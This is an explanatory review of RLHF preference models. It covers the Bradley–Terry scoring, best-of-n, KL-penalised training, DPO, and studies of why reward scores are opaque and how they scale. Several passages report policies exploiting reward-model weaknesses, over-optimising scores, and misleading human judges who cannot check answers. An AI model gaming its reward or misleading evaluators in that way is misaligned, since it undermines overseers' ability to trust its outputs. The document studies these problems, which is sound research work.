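# Preference models trained on human comparisons: why their scores are hard to explain and whether they keep up with stronger language models

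## How a preference model turns human comparisons into one score

A preference model is a neural network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. It gives each answer a single number, the score, and predicts that the person will prefer the answer with the higher score. Developers of language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use preference models in place of human readers because training a chatbot takes far more judgments than people can supply. After learning from a limited set of human choices, a preference model can quickly score any number of new answers, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the score serves as the reward in that training, many papers call the preference model a reward model.

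The now-familiar version of the method took shape in 2022. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) recounts that OpenAI, for InstructGPT, and Anthropic, for HH-RLHF, each trained a scoring network on human choices between pairs of responses and used its output as the reward. Critics have since complained that the score is not transparent and that the method scales poorly. Both complaints are vaguer than they sound, and making them precise requires some knowledge of how the method works.

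### From two answers to one number

A language model writes by sampling one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. To make a comparison, a developer generates two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the one they prefer. For example, if the prompt asks why bread dough has to rest, one answer might explain in four sentences what happens to the gluten, while the other gives a recipe with a line about yeast. The basic record of that choice contains the prompt, the preferred answer and the other answer, but not the person's reasons or whether the choice was easy.

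The people who make the comparisons vary widely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions workers hired through data-work platforms who do "preference selection". OpenAI's *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used two populations, one resembling ordinary ChatGPT users and one of experts who knew the company's policies better. Each population had its own preference model, since a model can only learn the tastes of the people whose choices it was trained on.

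A preference model is built from a language model. The last layer of a language model takes the network's internal summary of the text so far, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and turns it into one value for every token in the vocabulary. The developer replaces that layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the summary by a learned weight and adds up the results to produce a single score. *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes this "scalar head" as the typical construction, and its experiments use one on Flan-T5-XL, a language model with three billion parameters. The other layers stay in place and are trained further, so the preference model starts with the language model's ability to process text. It scores the two answers separately, each time taking only the prompt and one answer as input.

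At first the scores mean nothing, because the new layer's weights are arbitrary. They acquire a meaning through an assumption that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952: the chance that a person prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between the two items' scores. For answers y1 and y2 with scores r1 and r2, the Bradley–Terry model is

P(y1 preferred) = σ(r1 − r2), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

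The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches 1 as the first answer's score rises further above the second's.

Fitting then proceeds by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network until the choices that people really made come out as probable as possible. The probability of the whole set of choices is the product of the individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns it into a quantity to minimise. Each comparison contributes

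loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other).

Say the gluten answer scores 2.0 and the recipe 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.82, so the model expects 82 people in 100 to choose the gluten answer. If the person does choose it, the loss is −log 0.82, or 0.20. If the person wanted the recipe, the model had given that choice a probability of only 0.18, and the loss is 1.70. Other gaps work the same way:

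| Gap between the scores | Probability that the higher-scoring answer wins | Loss if the person agrees | Loss if the person disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 1.70 |
| 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

After each comparison, training nudges the preferred answer's score up and the other's down. This changes the network most when the model confidently predicted the wrong choice, because the strength of the nudge is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the person's choice. In the bread example, the strength is 0.18 if the person agrees with the model and 0.82 if not.

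When people disagree, the gap that fits their choices best depends on how they split. If 82 of 100 readers choose the gluten answer, the total loss over their choices is lowest at a gap of 1.5. If only 60 choose it, the loss is lowest at about 0.4. The gap is an estimate of how reliably people pick one answer over the other. How much better they find that answer affects the gap only by changing how often they pick it.

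Because every answer gets its own score, the model also predicts which answer people will prefer in pairs that nobody compared. If A scores 1.5 higher than B and B scores 1.0 higher than C, then A scores 2.5 higher than C, and the model predicts that A beats C 92 times in 100. These predictions make scores much more useful than a record of people's choices. But giving each answer a single score also means that the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent a population that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

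Adding 10 to both scores in the bread example makes them 12.0 and 10.5, but the gap is still 1.5, so every probability and loss stays the same. Both sets of scores therefore fit the comparisons equally well, and Go and colleagues note that developers usually choose one by shifting the scores until they average zero over the training data. Even then, the comparisons don't determine how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another, because people compare answers to the same prompt. A 2.0 on a question about bread and a 2.0 on a question about tax law need not stand for equally good answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a guide to models that decide in a single pass, likewise warns that a reward model's score carries a preference signal, but its absolute value has no meaning as a probability that the answer is correct.

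Researchers usually check the finished model by measuring its held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training on which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Random guessing would get 50%. Because people disagree, no model can reach 100% on most real data.

### Putting the score to work

The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the preference model scores them all, and the user receives the one with the highest score. With n = 16, the chosen answer sits on average at about the 94th percentile of what the language model would have written, as ranked by the preference model itself. The language model doesn't change, so every prompt requires computing n answers. To avoid this, a developer can collect the winning answers and train the language model on them, a step known as rejection sampling, which the RLHF Book's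 *Lecture 2* presents as the simplest complete route from a raw language model to one tuned on preferences. Researchers also like best-of-n because it has only one setting, n, and, as Go and colleagues point out, they can use it to study preference models without dealing with the many design choices of reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself, which in this role has the name of policy. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the preference model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more probable and the low-scoring ones less so. Then the cycle repeats with fresh answers. Left alone, the policy may drift towards strange text that happens to score well, text unlike anything in the comparisons. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The quantity to maximise, averaged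 over the policy's own answers, becomes

r(x, y) − β · log [ π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ],

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y|x) the probability that the policy now gives to that answer, and π_start(y|x) the probability that the starting model gave to it. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. If an answer scores 2.0 and has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the answer is worth 1.7 to the policy instead of 2.0.

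In the exact solution of this problem, the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to π_start(y|x) · e^(r/β), so a smaller β lets the reward pull the policy further from its starting point. Suppose the two bread answers were equally likely at the start. With β at 1, the ideal policy writes the gluten answer 4.5 times as often as the recipe. With β at 0.1, it does so about 3.3 million times as often. Real training runs stop well short of the ideal, which is one reason very small values of β can work. *CogEvol* (2026) sets β at 0.001 to train a system that generates teaching slides and interactive pages. Its rewards come from layout rules and a model that looks at the result, not from a preference model, but the penalty works the same way with any reward.

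Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, dispenses with the separate scoring network. It rests on turning the solution around: if the ideal policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the ideal policy. Rearranged, the formula gives

r(x, y) = β · log [ π(y|x) / π_start(y|x) ] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The unknown term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it drops out of the Bradley–Terry difference, just as the added 10 did. A developer can therefore replace r with the log-ratio in the loss above and train the language model directly on the recorded choices. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, also derives DPO from the solution of the KL-penalised problem. Tuning on pairs is now an ordinary commercial product. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* describes a service that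 takes prompts with a preferred and a dispreferred answer and makes the preferred kind more probable. A model tuned by DPO still contains a score for every answer, but the score is awkward to read off because computing the ratio requires a copy of the starting model, as Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment* pointed out in 2024. Complaints about learning one score from comparisons therefore apply to DPO too.

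### What the two charges mean

Go and colleagues put the charges side by side in 2023, when they wrote of the standard method's "lack of transparency and scalability".

A preference model is not transparent in the sense that its score does not show its reasons. Anyone can download an open preference model, inspect every weight and reproduce a score exactly without knowing whether the gluten answer scored 2.0 for being accurate, being short or opening with a friendly remark, because all of these feed into one sum. Sodhi and colleagues write of their own field that developers "often don't deeply understand what the RM is actually rewarding" (RM is short for reward model).

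Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, used a freely available preference model to score one sentence as it grew word by word. "I love to walk" received −0.385 and "I love to walk the dog" 2.305. The highest score, 2.377, went to a fragment that broke off in the middle of a question, and the score fell to 1.298 once the question was complete. This is weak evidence of bad judgement, because preference models are trained on finished answers rather than half-sentences. Developers are aware of the problem and often discount truncated answers in training. The example does illustrate that the scores come without reasons, since a complete, sensible answer also receives only a number.

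*Scales poorly* covers three separate claims, and an argument for one of them can easily pass for an argument for another.

One claim is that using a larger preference model and more comparisons does not fix the model's errors. Researchers can test this by training larger models on more comparisons and checking whether held-out accuracy rises and known biases shrink.

Another claim is about optimising harder against the same preference model, for example by raising n from 16 to 1,000 or running reinforcement learning for longer. The claim is that past some point, the score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

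The remaining claim concerns policies that outperform the people who judge them. A person who compares two long proofs and can check neither will probably choose the one that reads more convincingly. The error is then in the comparison data before any model is trained on it. Go and colleagues had this problem in mind when they warned that unassisted people would find it increasingly hard to give feedback as language models improved.

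Fixing one of these problems can leave the others untouched. A larger preference model trained on mistaken human choices will reproduce the mistakes more faithfully. Even if the human judges are flawless, a policy can still find the rare answers that a small preference model overrates. In practice, the problems interact. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on one of its open language models, found that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when the reward model was small. NVIDIA responded to this harder optimisation by training a larger reward model on more data.

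### Where human comparisons still count in 2026

Large parts of training no longer need a preference model. In mathematics and programming, a program can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the code against tests. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) treats reinforcement learning on such verifiable rewards as a separate method alongside RLHF. But *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that rule-based checks struggle even within mathematics, where a proof can be correct in many ways and the same answer can be written in many forms. For advice, essays and conversation, there may be no known solution to check against.

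Preference models can grade nearly any task, but they need human comparisons as training data and can be opaque, according to *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026). The alternative is a rubric, a set of written criteria. A language model grades each answer against the criteria, and a formula combines the grades into a reward. Rubrics make explicit what is being rewarded, but the result depends heavily on how well the language model applies them. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), reports on several leading Chinese models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, suggest a growing use of rubric-like criteria, though developers often document the practice only in part.

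*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports abandoning scalar preference models altogether for tasks that are hard to verify. They were replaced by a generative judge, a language model that gives its verdict as text, guided by rubrics. The same network is trained to write the answers and also judges them. The method still uses a small, varied set of human annotations. *GLM-5* (2026) describes using several kinds of grader together. According to the paper, models that output a score directly give steady signals and take little compute, but the model being trained can exploit them more easily. Generative judges are harder to exploit but give noisier grades. The paper does not say whether either kind was trained on human comparisons.

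NVIDIA has moved from Bradley–Terry models to generative judges but still trains them on human comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) argues that generative judges generalise better and so lower the risk that a policy games the reward. Its judge was trained on people's choices from the HelpSteer3 dataset and from part of a collection of about 140,000 votes on the public comparison site LMArena. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge of this design reads the conversation and two candidate answers, reasons in writing about the strengths and weaknesses of each, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a judge trained on human preferences supplied rewards throughout the main stage of reinforcement learning, and again in a closing stage of RLHF alone. NVIDIA was still gathering new comparisons for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026). There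 the judge compares every answer from the policy with a fixed answer from another company's model and grades it on several criteria, and the policy trains on the average of those grades as a single reward.

The classical design is still common. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, also from October 2026, treats the Bradley–Terry formulation as the one that "dominates current practice" among reward models. DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's choices seem to contradict this, unless it describes the field as a whole and not every leading developer. In March 2026, Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI described reward models, trained on millions of human judgements, as the predominant mechanism in RLHF, and the ones they examined were classifiers of the InstructGPT type. OpenAI has also used looser signals. Its *Expanding on sycophancy* describes an April 2025 update that added a reward based on users'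 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which rate one answer without comparing it to another.

Anthropic and Google publish less. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from November 2025, lists human-preference data among the materials for the later stages of training, and Google (2026) repeated the statement the following July. These disclosures show that human preferences still shape both companies' models, but not whether the data train a network with a scalar head, a generative judge or the language model directly.

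## The view that a single learned score is the fault

Go and colleagues blamed the design of the preference model. They named three problems: the score is opaque, people find it harder to judge models as the models improve, and the preference model can overfit. A network with billions of adjustable weights can pick up accidental patterns in its comparisons, and a policy trained hard on the score will then exploit them. Opacity matters most for a preference such as helpfulness, which combines many qualities. The difficulty of judging would affect any method that relies on human choices, including their own remedy, which adds up a language model's grades for separate qualities.

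Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, drew up a much fuller list. They call a problem tractable if better practice within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if overcoming it would take a different method. Their fundamental problems include these:

- A preference model can learn a poor stand-in for what people want, even from correctly labelled comparisons.
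- A policy trained on an imperfect score will exploit the imperfections.
- One score cannot represent people who disagree. In earlier projects, annotators agreed with each other or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time.
- People judge difficult tasks badly, and a policy can mislead them.

They class the evaluation of preference models as tractable, but the usual method is circular. Developers train a policy on the score and then ask people whether they approve of the result. If a taste for confident prose distorted the original comparisons, it will distort this check too.

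The paper's appendix supports a weaker claim than the word "fundamental" suggests. Casper and colleagues call the failure to learn from correct labels "marginal" there, because better sampling would reduce it. They call the problem of a divided society "trivial", because it limits every approach to aligning AI. They argue that better methods can ease the fundamental problems but RLHF cannot fully solve them, so developers need other safeguards too.

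Both papers describe the field in 2023, and researchers have since tested many of these claims. The first question is why a single learned score would be opaque or unstable. Later sections cover what audits can recover, which biases persist, what harder training does, whether people can still judge, and whether other judges do better.

### Many mixtures, one number

Different mixtures of qualities can add up to the same score. As a greatly simplified example, suppose a preference model gives an answer one point for each unit of accuracy and half a point for each unit of friendliness. The gluten answer's 2.0 could come from two units of accuracy and no friendliness, one of accuracy and two of friendliness, or four of friendliness alone. Reinforcement learning uses only the total, so it rewards all three combinations equally. If friendliness is easier to produce than accuracy, training will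 tend to produce friendliness.

In this toy case, anyone could settle the matter by reading the two weights. A real preference model might have 4,096 numbers in the sum. Its score is then one equation in 4,096 unknowns, so there are 4,095 independent ways to change the numbers without changing the score. The numbers are also unlabeled. Earlier layers compute them from the text using billions of other weights, and a single number may respond a little to accuracy, tone and bullet points.

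An overall score can also hide weaknesses on particular kinds of preference. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested reward models on several kinds separately, including harmlessness, and found that no model ranked high on all of them. The paper suggests that the comparisons may focus on some qualities and neglect others, or that training may balance the qualities poorly. But the result also shows that researchers can find information about separate qualities inside the network.

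The score averages over people as well as over qualities. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) argue that interpreting a model with one output layer cannot separate the values a population shares from those that vary between individuals. They instead split each user's weights into a common part and a personal part. On synthetic data, this method recovered the personal differences they had built in.

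*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further and argues that an aggregated model cannot distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split. That claim is too strong for a Bradley–Terry model, which would learn a large score gap for the unanimous pair and no gap for the split one. But the model cannot distinguish a pair that everyone finds equally good from a pair that divides people evenly into two firm camps, because both produce a fifty-fifty split and a score gap of zero.

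### Different reasons for the same choices

Even a perfect understanding of the model's weights would not show why people chose as they did, because several explanations may fit the same comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) lists as a limitation that the method often learns correlations instead of the causes of the feedback.

Suppose that a model scores only accuracy and length, and that in every pair collected the more accurate answer is also the longer one, by one unit of each. People choose that answer 88 times in 100. A gap of 2 fits their choices, because σ(2) is 0.88. The gap here is the weight on accuracy plus the weight on length, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit equally well. Now take a new pair in which the accurate answer is one unit *shorter*. The gap becomes the weight on accuracy minus the weight on length, and the models part ways:

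| Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Chance that the accurate answer wins when it is longer | Chance that it wins when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

All four models have the same loss and the same held-out accuracy, because the held-out comparisons contain the same coincidence. A million more comparisons of this kind would not distinguish them. Which one a developer gets depends on the network's starting point and the details of training.

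Anyone who knows about the tie can easily break it by collecting pairs in which the accurate answer is shorter. If people choose the accurate answer in nine of ten such pairs, those ten choices are e^16, or about nine million, times as probable under the weights (2, 0) as under (0, 2). But somebody has to think of collecting such pairs, and a real network can use thousands of patterns that nobody has listed.

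Casper and colleagues write that many reward functions can fit the data even when the data are infinite, but the theory they cite is more qualified. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studied idealised decision problems with finitely many situations and actions. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and people compare every possible pair of behaviours repeatedly, the only remaining ambiguity concerns events that cannot occur, or adjustments that leave the best policy unchanged. Infinite data in this sense includes pairs in which the accurate answer is shorter, which are missing from the accuracy-and-length example no matter how much data it has.

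The guarantee no longer holds when a reward learned in one environment is used in another where very different situations can be reached. Skalse and colleagues point out that the learned reward then depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive biases. They also doubt that real people follow the assumed formula exactly.

Two models can also diverge without any such coincidence. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example with three answers, A, B and C. People choose A over C 99% of the time and B over C 98% of the time, and nobody compares A with B. One model learns 99.99% for A over C and another learns 98.01%, each within one percentage point of the true figure. The first model then predicts a 0.995 probability that people choose A over B, and the second predicts 0.50. (The paper prints 0.96 for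 the first, but its formula gives 0.995.) The predictions differ this much because a small change in a probability near 100% produces a large change in score. A leads C by 9.2 in the first model and 3.9 in the second, while B leads C by 3.9 in both.

### Models that agree on the data and disagree beyond it

To measure this instability, Go and colleagues trained two standard preference models, each with three billion parameters, on non-overlapping sets of 10,000 comparisons. A smaller language model wrote 256 answers to each of 100 new prompts. For each prompt, they took the answer that model A scored highest out of n and compared A's score for it with model B's. The gap between the two scores grew as n rose to 256. Swapping A and B gave the same result. In a further test with training sets of 100 to 10,000 comparisons, the standard models agreed poorly, especially when trained on little data.

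The gap can widen even if the models are good, because picking the answer that A scores highest tends to pick one that A overrates. Go and colleagues expected some gap for this reason. If the two models' scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.8, B will on average score A's winner 0.35 standard deviations lower than A does when A picks from 16 answers, and 0.57 lower when it picks from 256. Go and colleagues' compositional models, trained under the same conditions, stayed much closer together, and this comparison is more informative than the gap alone. Ten thousand comparisons is also a small training set for a network of that size.

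Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared preference models trained on the same data. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, which gave 25 preference models per task and size. The models in each set of 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At three billion parameters, their accuracy on a dialogue task averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

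When two preference models with different pretraining each selected the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time. Some of this disagreement may be harmless, since several of the answers may be about equally good. But models with different pretraining from the selector also scored the winning answer significantly lower than models with the same pretraining did, which is harder to dismiss. This gap remained at the largest size. During reinforcement learning on a summarisation task, the models' rankings agreed less and less, particularly when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak. Agreement does not prove quality either, because Eisenstein and colleagues also found errors that all the models in a group shared.

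More recent work finds similar variation. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten reward models with the same data and settings, and the ten gave widely varying scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. The spread may exaggerate the disagreement, because adding a constant to all of a model's scores for a prompt doesn't change how it ranks the answers. Comparing rankings avoids that problem. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how several reward models ranked everyday items such as "bike lane" and "sliced bread". The rank correlation between two models (Kendall's τ) averaged 0.55, so they ordered about 78% of pairs the same way on average. The paper concludes that reward models with similar training objectives are not interchangeable.

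### Why critics expect the problem to grow

A weak language model's answers about bread dough differ in a few obvious ways. A stronger model's answers might include a short explanation, a long tutorial and a calculation of how much water the flour can absorb, which differ in many ways. Suppose that answers vary in 30 qualities but the comparisons vary them in only 20 independent ways. The comparisons then leave ten directions among the weights undetermined, just as they left one undetermined when accuracy and length always moved together. The number of undetermined directions rises as answers become longer and more varied, unless the comparisons become equally varied.

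Stronger models also answer questions in domains that the comparisons never covered. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* argues that reward models are especially uncertain there, and that full coverage is unaffordable because even well-funded projects collect at most hundreds of thousands of judgments. That figure is out of date, since OpenAI now describes reward models trained on millions. But the argument still holds, because a million judgments about cooking and essays may not be enough to determine how to score a legal strategy.

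Training moves the policy towards unfamiliar answers. Casper and colleagues note that features that the preference model overrates become more common in the policy's answers, while those it underrates disappear. New comparisons between those answers may then vary too little to correct these mistakes. Critics expect a more capable policy to find and exploit such mistakes more readily.

Casper and colleagues cite *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) as evidence for this. It trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated environments and looked for sudden changes in behaviour as the agents' capacity grew. In a traffic simulation, a reward that punished lane changes too lightly produced such a change, and true performance fell. A reward that punished acceleration too lightly caused no sudden change and no fall in performance. This suggests that some flaws become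 harmful only when the agent is capable enough. But the rewards were hand-written and the researchers already knew their flaws, so the experiment shows that stronger agents can exploit a reward more, not that the reward becomes harder to explain. The tests with T5 and Flan-T5 do not show this either, because they varied the preference models and their data while keeping the policy's ability fixed.

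### Would any learned judge have the same fault?

Defenders of the single score can reply that every model learned from finite data has this problem. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) showed that several models trained to answer questions about images gave similar answers while relying on different visual features. Casper and colleagues themselves say that many of the problems they list apply to machine learning in general.

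The remedy that Go and colleagues proposed has the same problem. They fitted weights for the same named qualities to the same comparisons twice, once with GPT-3.5 grading the qualities and once with Flan-T5. The weight on readability was 0.184 with GPT-3.5 and −0.120 with Flan-T5. The weight on relevance also changed sign, from 0.071 to −0.056. The weights may differ partly because the two models grade differently. But most of the qualities also rise and fall together, as accuracy and length do in the example, so their separate weights are hard to determine from the comparisons.

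So the reply answers the claim that a single score *causes* the ambiguity, but it is much weaker against the complaint about opacity. With 14 named weights, anyone can see that the two versions disagree about readability and can collect pairs to test that disagreement. A researcher comparing two ordinary preference models can see that the scores differ, but must first work out which qualities are responsible. The reply is also weaker against a judge whose criteria and weights people write down in advance, because nobody has to infer those from comparisons. However, the language model that applies the criteria is still a learned judge with its own ambiguities.

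The single score is easiest to defend against the criticism that it overfits, and some of the evidence is in Go and colleagues' own appendix. They used each preference model to select the best of 16 answers and had Claude 2 compare the selection with a random answer from the same 16. On conversations from HH-RLHF, the selections of the standard model trained on their small sample won 59% of the time. Those of another single-score model, built on a different network and trained on a larger and more varied collection, won 83% of the time. On a second dataset, of questions and replies from online forums, the figures were closer, at 56% and 62%.

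## The view that more data and larger models mend the fault

Optimists about the standard design would expect Go and colleagues' more broadly trained single-score model to do well, as it did. They think preference models make mistakes because they are small and trained on too few comparisons. Language models improved predictably as developers added data and parameters. Their loss follows a power law, so each doubling of the data lowers it by about the same percentage. If preference models follow a similar law, developers could fix most of their errors by spending more on data and larger models, without replacing the single score.

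### Fifteen million forum votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for such a law. They needed far more comparisons than paid annotators could supply, so they took pairs of replies to the same question from public forums and treated the reply with more net votes as preferred. In a trial with 800,000 pairs each from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, the StackExchange pairs produced the best model on every benchmark. They therefore used only StackExchange for the main runs, training language models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.

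Voters may never have weighed the two replies in a pair against each other, so their vote totals are not quite a comparison. Even so, pairs one or two votes apart trained a model about as well as pairs eleven or more votes apart. A model trained only on the mathematics board also did about as well on general tests as one trained on the whole site.

Wang and colleagues then tracked the loss on twelve test sets of three kinds:

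| Kind of test | How the two answers differ | What more training data did to the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (3 sets) | One contains a planted error, strays from the question or leaves part of it out | Fell as a power law at all three sizes |
| Objective (6 sets) | One is correct and the other wrong, in code, mathematics, knowledge or following instructions | 1.5B: no improvement on any set. 7B: fell slightly on two sets and rose on harder ones. 72B: fell consistently |
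| Subjective (3 sets) | A person or GPT-4 preferred one of them | Soon levelled off or rose, at every size |

The adversarial result is the best evidence for this view. Critics worry that a policy will learn to write polished answers that miss the point, but even the smallest model got steadily better at catching such answers in these tests. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weakness may come from too little training data. More data is not always enough, though, since training on 15 million pairs did not improve the 1.5-billion-parameter model on the objective tests.

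But rule-based checks have already replaced preference models in much of mathematics and programming. Wang and colleagues consider preference models indispensable for subjective qualities, and the loss did not fall for those qualities.

### Why the subjective results stayed flat

Wang and colleagues attribute this to style. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of the pairs in which the preferred reply was longer, but on only 57% of those in which it was shorter. With more training the first figure held steady and the second rose, so the model was relying less on length. If the people whose choices make up a test set like long answers, a model that has stopped rewarding length will predict those choices less accurately, even if it has improved in every other way.

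To test this, they added terms for length, lists, headings and bold type to the model's score gap and fitted the terms' weights to each test set. This gives every preference model the largest improvement those features can provide. If style were the whole explanation, the corrected loss should fall as the training data grow.

Correcting for style revealed a benefit from size, since the 72-billion-parameter model then beat the 7-billion one except on the choices made by GPT-4. More training data still brought no improvement, which Wang and colleagues call an open question. The style explanation fits especially poorly with the results on HelpSteer2, a dataset from trained annotators who followed guidelines, because those results were also flat and the correction barely changed them.

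A mismatch between two groups of people would explain more. StackExchange voters judge replies to mostly technical questions, so learning their tastes more exactly may not help a model predict what visitors to a chatbot site want. Wang and colleagues suspect a conflict of this kind, and their fine-tuning experiments are consistent with it. When they fine-tuned their largest model on about 7,000 comparisons from HelpSteer2 and tested it on votes from LMArena, its accuracy was 62.2% without earlier training on the forum data and 65.5% with it. When they instead used about 800,000 comparisons from another collection, RLHFlow, accuracy was 67.6% without the forum data and 68.3% with it. Training on the large set of ordinary comparisons alone therefore gave higher accuracy on this test than training on 15 million forum pairs and then the small set. Wang and colleagues conclude that progress on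 subjective preferences depends more on better annotation than on additional pretraining data.

### Forty million pairs and the people who checked them

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) focused on annotation. They gathered 40 million pairs from public datasets, nearly all with text written by language models, and set out to find which labels to trust.

In the first stage, fewer than 20 annotators checked a small part of the collection. They could consult search engines and language models but had to make the final judgement themselves. Language models then labelled similar pairs, using the human-checked pairs as examples. Liu and colleagues trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on the machine-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-checked ones and searched the collection for pairs similar to those it had got wrong. They ran this cycle eight times and accumulated about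 a million pairs.

The second stage was fully automated. A preference model trained only on human-checked pairs scored the remaining tens of millions. A pair stayed in if its original label agreed with that model and also with either the language-model judges or the best model from the first stage. The final selection contained 26 million pairs. The annotators had produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, so the whole selection relied on roughly 100,000 human judgements.

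The resulting preference models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The best one trained on the 26 million pairs, built on Llama 3.1, averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, which is almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. Larger models still scored higher among the four built on Qwen3, which have 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and averaged 70.9, 75.2, 77.8 and 79.3. But the Llama model, trained on the same pairs, beat the Qwen3 model of the same size by 6.5 points, more than the 4.1 points that the Qwen3 models gained between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters.

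These models also improved where WorldPM had not. On the LMArena votes, the best of them reached 77.3%, against 64.2% for the earlier 70-billion-parameter model. So WorldPM's flat curves did not show the limit of how well those votes can be predicted. Training on similar data probably helps on this test. When Liu and colleagues trained a separate model on each popular public dataset, the one trained on 100,000 LMArena votes scored highest, at 69.4%, but it averaged only 61.7 over all seven benchmarks.

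Quantity by itself achieved almost nothing. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs failed to improve on the starting model. Pooling all the public datasets gave an average of 68.9, slightly worse than the best single dataset on its own. The way people checked the labels mattered much more:

| How Liu and colleagues selected additional pairs | Gain in average score |
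|---|---|
| Language models alone | 0.1 |
| People who saw only the conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| People who also had notes on what a good answer needs | 1.1 |
| People with the notes, search engines and language models | 3.2 |

The first row comes from a separate experiment, so its figure is only roughly comparable with the rest. Still, the table is evidence against the idea that any additional comparisons will do. The people in the second row worked much as annotators traditionally have, and their judgements helped little.

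### Correcting errors or choosing a side

Liu and colleagues also reversed the labels of the 14 million pairs they had discarded. Adding these pairs raised the best model's average from 85.8 to 88.6. They describe this as correcting preferences, which would mean that a large share of public labels are backwards.

Wang and colleagues saw the same effect in forum votes but interpreted it differently. They took an existing preference model and picked out the StackExchange pairs on which the voters disagreed with it most strongly. A model trained on those pairs scored 15.8% on the benchmark RewardBench. Reversing its choices would give 84.2%, about as good as a model trained on pairs where the voters and the existing model agreed. Wang and colleagues argue that keeping only the pairs where the two agree selects voters who share the existing model's preferences, rather than removing noise, and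 that the new model learns those preferences.

Liu and colleagues' reading is more natural for questions of fact and code, where a label can simply be wrong. They estimate that about three quarters of their pairs are objective in this way. For the rest, a higher benchmark score may mean only that the model has learned one side's preferences more consistently. Liu and colleagues concede that they did not check the reversed pairs closely and that some may reflect unrepresentative judgements.

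### Standing on RewardBench 2

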